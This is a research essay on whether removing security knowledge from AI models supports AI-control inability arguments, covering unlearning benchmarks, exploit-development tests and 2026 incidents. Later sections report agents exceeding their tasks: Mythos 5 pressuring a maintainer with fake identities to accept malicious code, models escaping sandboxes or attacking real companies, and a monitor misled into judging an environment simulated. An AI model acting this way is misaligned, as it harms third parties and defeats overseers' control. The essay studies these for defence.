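| Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LIRA suppressed written answers far more than RMU did, and RMU's answers were often nonsense. But RMU also appears harmless in this table, although it lowered Zephyr-7B's computer security score by 20 points. The discrepancy may be partly because the studies used different models. It is also likely that this test could miss damage to a reviewer's knowledge, because general computing questions are further from hacking than computer security questions. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA may leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and only prevent its expression.

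They also found a problem with WMDP-Cyber itself. They read a sample of 128 questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about which command compresses files. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge should still get many of those right. Gemma 2 9B started at 58%, so if it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and did as well as before on the other 20, it would score

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

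If the model got all 20 right, it would score about 37%, which is what it scored after LIRA. By the same calculation, Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, should have stayed at about 28% after AGTAO if it had kept its harmless knowledge, but it fell to 25.3%. The gap and the sample are both small, but AGTAO may have removed a little more harmless knowledge than its MMLU scores suggest.

### Why other methods remove less

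Other recent results are mixed. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP-Cyber scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU. The method in *SHRED* (2026) lowered WMDP-Cyber scores by only three to five points on Zephyr-7B, and stronger settings made the MMLU score collapse. This is a weak test of separability because the method uses no harmless text to protect the model's other knowledge, and *SHRED* describes WMDP as outside the method's intended scope.

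Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, offers a more precise way to think about entanglement. A layer of the network multiplies its incoming activations, a list of numbers *h*, by a table of weights *W*. Unlearning adds a change Δ*W* to that table. To protect harmless knowledge, Ronchetti ran harmless questions from the same field through the model and recorded the main directions in which their activations varied. Call these directions *V*. The new weights are

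*W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

where *I* leaves its input as it is. The bracket deletes any part of an activation that lies along the protected directions before the change can act on it. If a harmless question's activations lie entirely along those directions, the layer treats that question exactly as before.

In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which left most of the dimensions free for unlearning. A version of the method that edits the weights in one step kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matching harmless questions. But the WMDP-Cyber score fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% on a Gemma model and from 38.4% to 31.5% on a Granite model.

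The small drop may be due to the bracket in the formula, which protects anything that lies along the harmless directions, including hazardous knowledge. If a question about attacking a program activates mostly the same directions as one about repairing it, the edit can hardly affect either. Ronchetti also edited only part of the network, which may also have limited the effect.

### How models acquired practical attack skill

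These tests mostly measure recall. In the standard WMDP procedure, the tester takes whichever of the four answer letters the model rates most likely, so the model can't work the answer out, run a program or look anything up, as it would when attacking a real system.

The gap between answering questions about security and solving security challenges can be large. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, by now an old model, correctly answered 87.83% of multiple-choice questions drawn from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. It solved only 19.5% of the actual challenges. Letting it retrieve relevant information as it worked raised that to 36.5%, so facts helped, but it still failed most of the challenges.

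Newer models are far better at the practical part. In 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 security challenges of this kind. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4% of the challenges at the hardest level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The difference between the top two is within the margin of error.

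UK AISI also tested the models on a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes later tests in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. Nobody was defending the network, so the results show skill at attacking weakly protected systems.

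The Decoder reported that UK AISI saw these results as part of a trend in which attack skill emerges as a by-product of better reasoning, coding and autonomy. The institute seems to have been more tentative. Dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports only that more attack skill could follow quickly if it is emerging this way.

Security skill and general programming skill have grown at similar rates, which gives this reading some support. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. A common source would lead to similar growth rates, but so could developers adding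 more training in both skills.

Anthropic was better placed to know about its own model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities. They described the abilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and said the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

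This is strong evidence that a model can become good at hacking without special training in it, but much weaker evidence that a model could do so without any security text in its training data. Anthropic did not say that it had removed such text, and ordinary web pages and code contain a great deal about vulnerabilities. Better reasoning may have let Mythos Preview use knowledge it already had, in which case filtering out that knowledge could still limit its hacking ability.

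### The argument that attacks can be reasoned out

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that filtering training data would make little difference because it relies on the mistaken assumption that harmful behaviour comes from identifiable pieces of that data. An attacker can often construct a new attack without a memorised example, by reading a program and working out where its assumptions fail. Deleting published attacks leaves that ability in place, and it matters most for the many obscure programs that never appeared in the training data.

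They add that agents can look up missing information as they work, and that the odds favour the attacker. A criminal who can cheaply attack thousands of targets needs only a few successes, so a filter has to catch nearly everything.

The last point applies less to AI control than to crime. An untrusted model inside a company has one main target, and a failed attempt may expose it, so a filter that made it fail more often would help. The point about obscure software applies better to AI control. A company's internal tools are mostly private, so an outside developer's filter would find few facts about them to remove. The untrusted model would have to learn how the tools work by reading their code, which is also what the company uses it for.

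Zhuo and colleagues support the argument with earlier research on what agents can do, not with an experiment on a filtered model. The argument is plausible for any attack that consists mainly of careful reading. But security work includes several tasks that may depend on general skill to different degrees.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The clearest difference so far is between vulnerability discovery (finding a flaw in software) and exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Vulnerability discovery resembles ordinary debugging, since both involve reading code and noticing where it could go wrong. Exploit development usually also requires detailed knowledge of a particular system's memory management and defenses.

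Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that it almost never developed an exploit unaided in Anthropic's internal tests. In one experiment, it tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced 181 working exploits.

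*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The models received each flaw along with the patch that fixed it. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also gained full control of the program in 21 cases, while no other model did so in any case under the same conditions. On a second benchmark of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by the intended route and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

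So a model can be good at programming and finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. That is encouraging for AI control, because a reviewer looking for sabotage mainly needs to find flaws, whereas a model breaking out of a well-built sandbox would probably have to exploit one. If exploit development depends on specialised knowledge, a developer could try to remove that knowledge and leave the reviewer's skills largely intact. Removing it would help less against planted flaws, since the saboteur may not have to write the exploit.

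Some evidence suggests that specialised training matters. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, found that further training on exploit data raised a model's coverage of exploit-building capabilities from 12.96% to 19.05%. The gain was modest, and the model still didn't reach the most advanced levels.

Mythos Preview is evidence for the opposite view. If it improved so much at exploit development without explicit training, then Opus 4.6 may have lacked general ability more than particular facts. If so, the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them would close as models improve, and developers couldn't rely on it. Zhuo and colleagues' argument therefore looks strong for finding flaws but less certain for exploiting them, where both specialised training and general ability seem to contribute.

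### How both sets of results can be right

The unlearning studies measure how well small models recall facts, while the practical tests measure how well some of the most capable models solve problems. A simple calculation shows how the same removal could look very effective in one setting and much less effective in the other.

Suppose a model remembers any given security fact with probability *q*. If it doesn't remember the fact, it can work it out or look it up with probability *r*. A multiple-choice test gives it no time for that, so it has to guess, and its expected score is

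*q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ 4

A practical task may require several facts. If it needs *n* of them, and the model's chances on each are independent, the probability that it gets them all is

(*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)ⁿ

Now suppose that unlearning reduces *q* from 80% to 20%, and compare a weak model that can recover a missing fact 10% of the time with a strong one that can do so 90% of the time. With invented figures and a task that requires five facts, the results are:

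| Model | Multiple-choice score before and after | Success at the task before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*r* = 10%) | 85% → 40% | 37% → 0.2% |
| Strong (*r* = 90%) | 85% → 40% | 90% → 66% |

The multiple-choice scores are identical, but removal almost eliminates the weak model's chance of success and reduces the strong model's by only about a quarter. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell which had happened. A low WMDP-Cyber score is therefore poor support for an inability argument about a strong model.

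The effect of removal also depends on how many facts a task requires. If an attack requires 20 separate facts, removal lowers the strong model's chance of success from 67% to 19%. Removing knowledge could therefore hinder exploit development more than vulnerability discovery, if exploits require more specialised facts. Removal would have less effect if the model could find everything it needed in a single manual, because its chances of getting each fact would then not be independent.

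The calculation leaves out the ability to combine facts into a plan, which probably depends on the same reasoning that makes a model a good programmer. The AGTAO and LIRA results don't show that unlearning can remove that ability and leave programming intact. To find out how much attack skill remains without the facts, researchers would need to withhold security material from a highly capable model and then give it practical tasks. Anthropic did something closer to this with Claude Opus 5.

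## What happened when Anthropic left security tasks out of training?

In 2026 Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of two of its strongest programming models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and then tested how well they could attack software. Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as the stronger model for security, but worse at turning flaws into working attacks. This is close to what a developer would want from removing security knowledge. But Opus 5 was also far better at building attacks than Opus 4.8, even though neither model was trained on cybersecurity tasks. Leaving the tasks out may have limited Opus 5's attack skill, but that skill still grew quickly from one model to the next.

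### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic made its first attempt of this kind with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, when it reported that it had tried to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. It took a simpler approach with the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and "intentionally avoided" training them on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

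Leaving security tasks out of training is a much milder step than filtering security text out of pretraining. After pretraining, developers give a model tasks, a program or another model scores its attempts, and further training reinforces whatever led to high scores. In a cyber task, the model might have to find a flaw in a practice program or exploit one. A model trained without such tasks gets no deliberate practice at attacking, but its pretraining data still included a great deal of text about computer security.

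Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the report on abilities and safety released with the model, gives no sign that the company removed that reading material. Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, other datasets and text written by other models, and mentions cleaning and filtering only in general terms.

Anthropic also words the omission more loosely in the card than in the announcement, writing there that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. That does not rule out accidental practice. A programming model presumably spends much of its training fixing bugs, and some bugs are security flaws. It would be hard to remove everything from that training that could help an attacker.

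### What the tests measure

Anthropic ran the tests with its safeguard classifiers switched off, so the scores measure what the models could do, whether or not customers could get them to do it.

OSS-Fuzz separates finding flaws from developing exploits better than the other tests do. Anthropic built it from a Google project that continuously tests open-source software. The model gets one of about 830 starting points in 228 software projects, with no hint about what might be wrong there. It has to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. Crashing the program through a memory error scores 0.2. Greater control over the program scores higher, up to 1.0 for the ability to redirect what the program does next.

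Firefox 147 tests only exploit development. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in that version of the browser, and tries to build an attack that can read and copy a secret. It makes five attempts per group, or 250 in all. Partial control of the program earns half a point. The test uses only part of the browser and leaves out the sandbox that normally surrounds it, so getting a full score is easier than taking control of a real user's computer.

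ExploitBench is the benchmark of 41 known V8 flaws on which Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models. It divides the path to full control into 16 steps and counts how many a model completes. Anthropic did ten runs on each flaw, 410 in total. In half of the runs, the model received a prompt to keep trying if it stopped early.

CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole operation. The model works its way through a simulated organisation with monitoring software and simulated employees, and must recover when a step goes wrong. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

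### Level at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them

| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with at least partial control (of 250) | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox 147 | Full exploits (of 250) | 22 | 131 | 221 |
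| ExploitBench | Complete exploits (of 410) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws in almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 got the top score about three times as often. On Firefox, Opus 5 gained at least partial control nearly as often as Mythos 5, but it went on to a full exploit in only 131 of those 218 trials (60%), compared with 221 of 225 (98%) for Mythos 5.

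The gap varies a lot between tests. Opus 5 produced 59% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on Firefox, 75% as many on ExploitBench and 31% as many on OSS-Fuzz. The OSS-Fuzz figure is based on only 4 exploits by Opus 5 and 13 by Mythos 5. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The Firefox difference is far too large to be explained by chance.

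Anthropic also tested the models on ExploitGym, where they have to write exploits for 869 real flaws. It reports that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when the models had two hours for each flaw. This result calls for some caution because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

The evidence that Opus 5 kept up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws is weaker than it looks. On Firefox, the model was given the crashes at the start and only had to choose among them and build on them, yet Anthropic treats its partial scores as a sign of skill at finding flaws. The remaining evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, which may have a ceiling. According to Anthropic's card for the later Mythos 5.1, that model found flaws in 78.7% of targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5 or Opus 5, even though it was better at exploiting them. Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7%. All four models scored between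 76% and 80% despite their different strengths, so the remaining targets may be out of reach in this test. If so, Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at finding difficult flaws without the score showing it.

If the pattern is real, it would favour AI control, because the attacker gets weaker while the reviewer can still find flaws. But OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find memory errors in open-source code, and a saboteur could plant many other kinds of flaw.

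### The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, whose system cards came out on 28 May and 24 July. Opus 5 still did much better on security tests. Full Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, complete ExploitBench exploits rose from 2 to 99, and the share of OSS-Fuzz targets with a finding doubled. The omission can't account for the difference, since it applied to both models. Anthropic says the difference arose because Opus 5 is more capable in general. Opus 5 did more than double its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, which tests software engineering.

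Counting only complete exploits makes the jump look more sudden than it was. In the ExploitBench runs with encouragement, Opus 4.8 completed an average of 5.56 of 16 steps and Opus 5 completed 10.14, less than twice as many. A complete exploit requires a series of successful steps, so their probabilities multiply, and a moderate improvement at each step greatly increases the chance of completing the exploit. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 60% of the time would complete all ten in about 0.6% of its attempts. At 85% per step, it would complete all ten in about 20% of its attempts.

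This is a problem for any inability argument based on leaving security tasks out of training. A margin that looked comfortable, two complete exploits in 410 runs, was gone by the next model. The average number of steps would give a developer better warning, because it rises before complete exploits become common.

Anthropic said the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, also likely came from general ability rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. The three models without targeted training completed 0, 2 and 99 exploits, and the most generally capable of them completed the 99.

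The step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had been smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that full exploits on Firefox rose from 1.2% of trials to 8.8%, while the two models scored about the same on OSS-Fuzz. Opus 4.7's low Firefox score is poor evidence that the attempt to reduce its cyber abilities worked, because Opus 4.6 had also almost never exploited Firefox flaws, and the comparison includes no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the attempt.

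Whatever effect the attempt had, Opus 4.7 was still good at CyberGym, a task closer to discovery than to exploit development. In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw and must trigger it in the real program. Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first try in 73.1% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Opus 4.8 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. On Firefox, Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 70.8% of trials, almost sixty times Opus 4.7's rate. So the contrast between discovery and exploit development already existed in the spring.

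### No gap on simulated networks

UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and found that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts.

The other two ranges are harder. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but adds basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July 2026. Opus 5 got further than any other, to step 22 of 23, though it averaged fewer steps than the two Mythos models. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and only Mythos Preview had completed it, in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 didn't complete it, but averaged more steps than Mythos 5.

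The ranges probably call for different skills than exploit development, which would explain how these results can coexist with a large gap in exploit development. UK AISI builds the ranges around weaknesses that are common in real networks, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An attacker who finds a password that works on two machines doesn't need to write a new browser exploit. It matters more to explore patiently, keep track of what has worked and combine many small steps, and a good programming agent gets plenty of practice at all of that.

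How much a model's weakness at developing exploits protects a company therefore depends on the company's systems. It should help if the only way out of a sandbox is a flaw nobody has exploited before, but it would help much less if someone had left a password in a file. UK AISI's ranges can't settle how Opus 5 would do against a well-run company, because they are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to the network.

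### Why this is not a clean experiment

To measure the effect of leaving out cyber tasks, Anthropic would have to train two versions of Opus 5 that differed only in whether they practised those tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in other ways too. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 and the general-use Claude Fable 5 are two configurations of the same model. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller. A larger model might be better at long, exacting work such as exploit development, regardless of what it had practised.

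But ordinary programming skill doesn't explain the gap. Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, another programming test. If building exploits took only programming skill, Opus 5 should have matched Mythos 5 on Firefox. This is the best reason to think the omission had some effect. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi also attributes part of the difference to the missing training, though he credits Mythos with qualities that come from being a bigger model as well.

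There are two reasons for doubt. First, Mythos 5 also remained ahead in biology research, and Anthropic's announcement mentions leaving out only cyber tasks. A general advantage in difficult technical subjects could explain both leads. Second, Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities either, according to Carlini and colleagues, yet it did better than Opus 5 on two of the three measures of exploit development below.

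| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 76.7% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 70.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average steps completed (of 16) | 9.90 | 10.14 | 10.80 |

The ExploitBench figures come from the runs with encouragement. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview three attempts at each flaw and the other two models five, so the small differences in that row mean little.

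A model can evidently be better than Opus 5 at building exploits without training aimed at that skill. This makes it harder to blame the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the omission of security tasks from Opus 5's training. The omission could still be a cause, because a model that nobody "explicitly trained" to attack software may still have been trained on some security tasks among thousands of others. Anthropic might have left exactly those tasks out of the later Opus models' training. Anthropic doesn't state in its comparison of the two models how much cyber training Mythos 5 had, which would be the most useful thing to know.

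If leaving out security tasks caused the whole gap, the result would show that practice matters more for developing exploits than for finding flaws. It would still be little evidence about the effects of removing knowledge, because Opus 5 was presumably trained on the same public security material as any other large model. Filtering that material out of pretraining might weaken exploit development further, but it might also weaken the ability to find flaws, which the omission seems to have left intact. A filtered reviewer might therefore be worse than Opus 5 at finding flaws.

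The tests also don't show how lasting the weakness is. A developer making an inability argument would need to try extra training on security tasks as part of elicitation. A model that has read about exploits but never practised building them might learn quickly, much as the models treated with RMU recovered their biology knowledge. Anthropic's tests gave the models time, tools and in some cases encouragement, but no practice at building exploits.

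### Opus 5.5 and the end of the gap

Anthropic released the next model in the series, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). By then Mythos 5.1 had raised the standard by producing full exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials and 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, and getting the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card.

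Opus 5.5 solved 67.6% of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.1 solved 61.7% and Opus 5 solved 53.0%, according to *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*, a Japanese account of the release (三村, 2026). In July, Anthropic had reported 33.7% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark. The choice of challenges or the way of running them had probably changed, and the 19-point difference shows how much such scores depend on the test's design. It would therefore be a mistake to compare these September scores with those in the first table.

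Cheaper models were also catching up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (28 September 2026) described the model's cyber abilities as comparable to those of Opus 5. Sonnet 5.5's predecessor, Sonnet 5, had completed no exploits on ExploitBench.

It is unclear whether Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training. In its summary of Opus 5's cyber results, Anthropic stated that the model had no specific training for such tasks, but the matching summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. If Anthropic had started to include these tasks, we can't tell from the new scores how long the gap would otherwise have lasted. If it was still leaving them out, general improvement made up for the missing practice within two months.

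## Does knowing less security stop a model from breaking out or sabotaging work?

Removing security knowledge prevents a harmful act only if the act requires that knowledge. In several incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI disclosed in 2026, AI agents attacked real people and companies during security tests. In most of the cases described below, the agent already had an open internet connection and needed no expert skill to get out. The exception was OpenAI's case, in which models escaped a closed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

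### Which harmful acts need expert skill

Breaking out of a well-built sandbox usually requires expert skill in developing exploits, which is mainly what removing security knowledge is meant to prevent. Other break-outs require only ordinary access or a mistake by whoever set up the environment, such as leaving a network connection open. In those cases the model needs persistence and general computing skill, which its developer wants it to have.

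Sabotage may need even less security knowledge than breaking out. A model that works as a programmer already has permission to change code, so it could spoil an experiment with a wrong calculation, without attacking anything. Planting a security flaw takes more knowledge, but programmers often create such flaws by accident.

Let *a* be the probability that a determined model gets out through expert exploit development, and *b* the probability that it gets out through ordinary access or a setup mistake. If the two are independent, the probability that it gets out at all is

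1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Removal lowers *a* and leaves *b* roughly where it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that it cuts *a* from 50% to 10%:

| Environment | Model gets out, before removal | Model gets out, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully set up (*b* = 5%) | 52.5% | 14.5% |
| Carelessly set up (*b* = 40%) | 70% | 46% |

Removing security knowledge cuts the risk by almost three quarters in the careful environment but by only a third in the careless one. It therefore helps developers most when they have already fixed the ordinary mistakes. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even specialist organisations had not fixed them.

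### UK AISI's July test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a security challenge on two cyber ranges, asking them to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

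In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Expert exploit development does not appear to have been decisive here. The agent used a connection that UK AISI had already given it, so it didn't have to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. Deceiving a maintainer mostly takes persuasion. Writing the malicious code did take some security knowledge, and a model without it might have written something less dangerous or given up sooner. The public accounts don't settle whether it would have, because the follow-up experiments varied the model's knowledge of its target but not its knowledge of security.

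Setup mistakes contributed too. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the permitted limits. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

### Agents that left their test environments

When OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic responded by searching its records. It found four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during security evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

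| Agent | How it reached outside systems | What happened | Was specialist knowledge decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (UK AISI's test) | Access granted | It offered malicious code to a real project, whose maintainer refused it | Not for access; unclear for the attack |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic's disclosure) | Connection left open | It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a real company's database | Not for access; unclear for the attack |
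| Claude Opus 4.7 | Connection left open | It copied and deleted data belonging to a real company | Not for access; unclear for the attack |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Connection left open | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | Not for access; unclear for the attack |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Connection left open | It broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | Not for access; unclear for the attack |
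| OpenAI's models | Unknown flaw in a closed sandbox | They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Exploit skill needed; role of specialist knowledge unclear |

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". They already had a connection, and removing their security knowledge could not have closed it. Removing that knowledge might still have limited what they did next, because breaking into a company's systems takes more than a connection. Anthropic mainly investigated why the models went ahead, so it is unclear whether models with less security knowledge would have failed.

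The Opus 4.7 incident is awkward for supporters of removal because Anthropic had tried to reduce that model's cyber abilities. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. The evaluation took place before release, so the tested version may not have had all of that training. If it had, the reduction wasn't enough to prevent the attacks.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating the limits more clearly might therefore have done more to prevent the attack than removing more of the model's security knowledge.

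In OpenAI's case, the agents did need to exploit a flaw, and removing security knowledge is meant to take away that ability. Because the flaw was new, a filter could only have removed background knowledge that helped the models find and exploit it. The models may have relied on that knowledge, or they may have worked out the attack from the code, as Zhuo and colleagues think attackers often can.

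Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. More security knowledge might not have prevented this mistake.

### How much ability a removal would have to suppress

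In December 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from its hardest cyber range. Zero Energy simulates a company network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger protections than The Last Ones, a range that no model had completed before April. Both of these OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

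GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If a model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

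The conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore show that the models can carry out a long attack on a fairly well-protected network, but not that they could do so unnoticed.

An earlier test by Irregular, the maker of CyScenarioBench, gives some idea of that difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in all the short challenges on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion challenges, it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

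The evasion score may matter as much as the exploitation score for AI control, since reviewers can still stop an attack they notice. On this evidence, the model had become better at exploitation, where it already scores close to the top of Irregular's scale, but had hardly improved at evasion. Removing security knowledge would have to reduce its exploitation ability, while monitoring would have to deal with its evasion ability.

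Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of cyber ability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Removing enough security knowledge to take GPT-6.2 Astra back to GPT-5.6 Sol's level on Zero Energy would go far beyond anything researchers have demonstrated. Yet Sol was one of the two models that took unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July test. A model that fails on a difficult network can evidently still do harm with an ordinary internet connection.

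### Written guidance and feedback from tools

There is little evidence on how much an agent depends on written security knowledge. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that added such knowledge instead of removing it. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 15 capture-the-flag challenges three times with each of four sets of written guidance, for a total of 180 runs. The model and its tools stayed the same throughout.

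| Written guidance | Length in tokens | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| With lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| With a solving procedure and attack templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| With all of this and a guide to using it | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The agent did slightly better with each longer set, but it succeeded in only four more runs with the longest than with the shortest. That difference of 8.9 percentage points is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the full guidance ranges from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need nearly 290 runs with each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. This one had 45 with each set, many of them repeats of the same challenge, so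 it can't show that the guidance was useless.

Chacko and colleagues suggest that feedback from the agent's tools took the place of written knowledge. The tools returned quick, precise results in a consistent format, so the agent could see whether an idea had worked and correct itself. They point to another benchmark in which written guidance raised success by 51.9 points on healthcare tasks, where they think feedback is weak or delayed, but by only 4.5 points in software engineering. If they are right, guidance should help a security agent more when its tools give poorer feedback, but they have not yet tested this.

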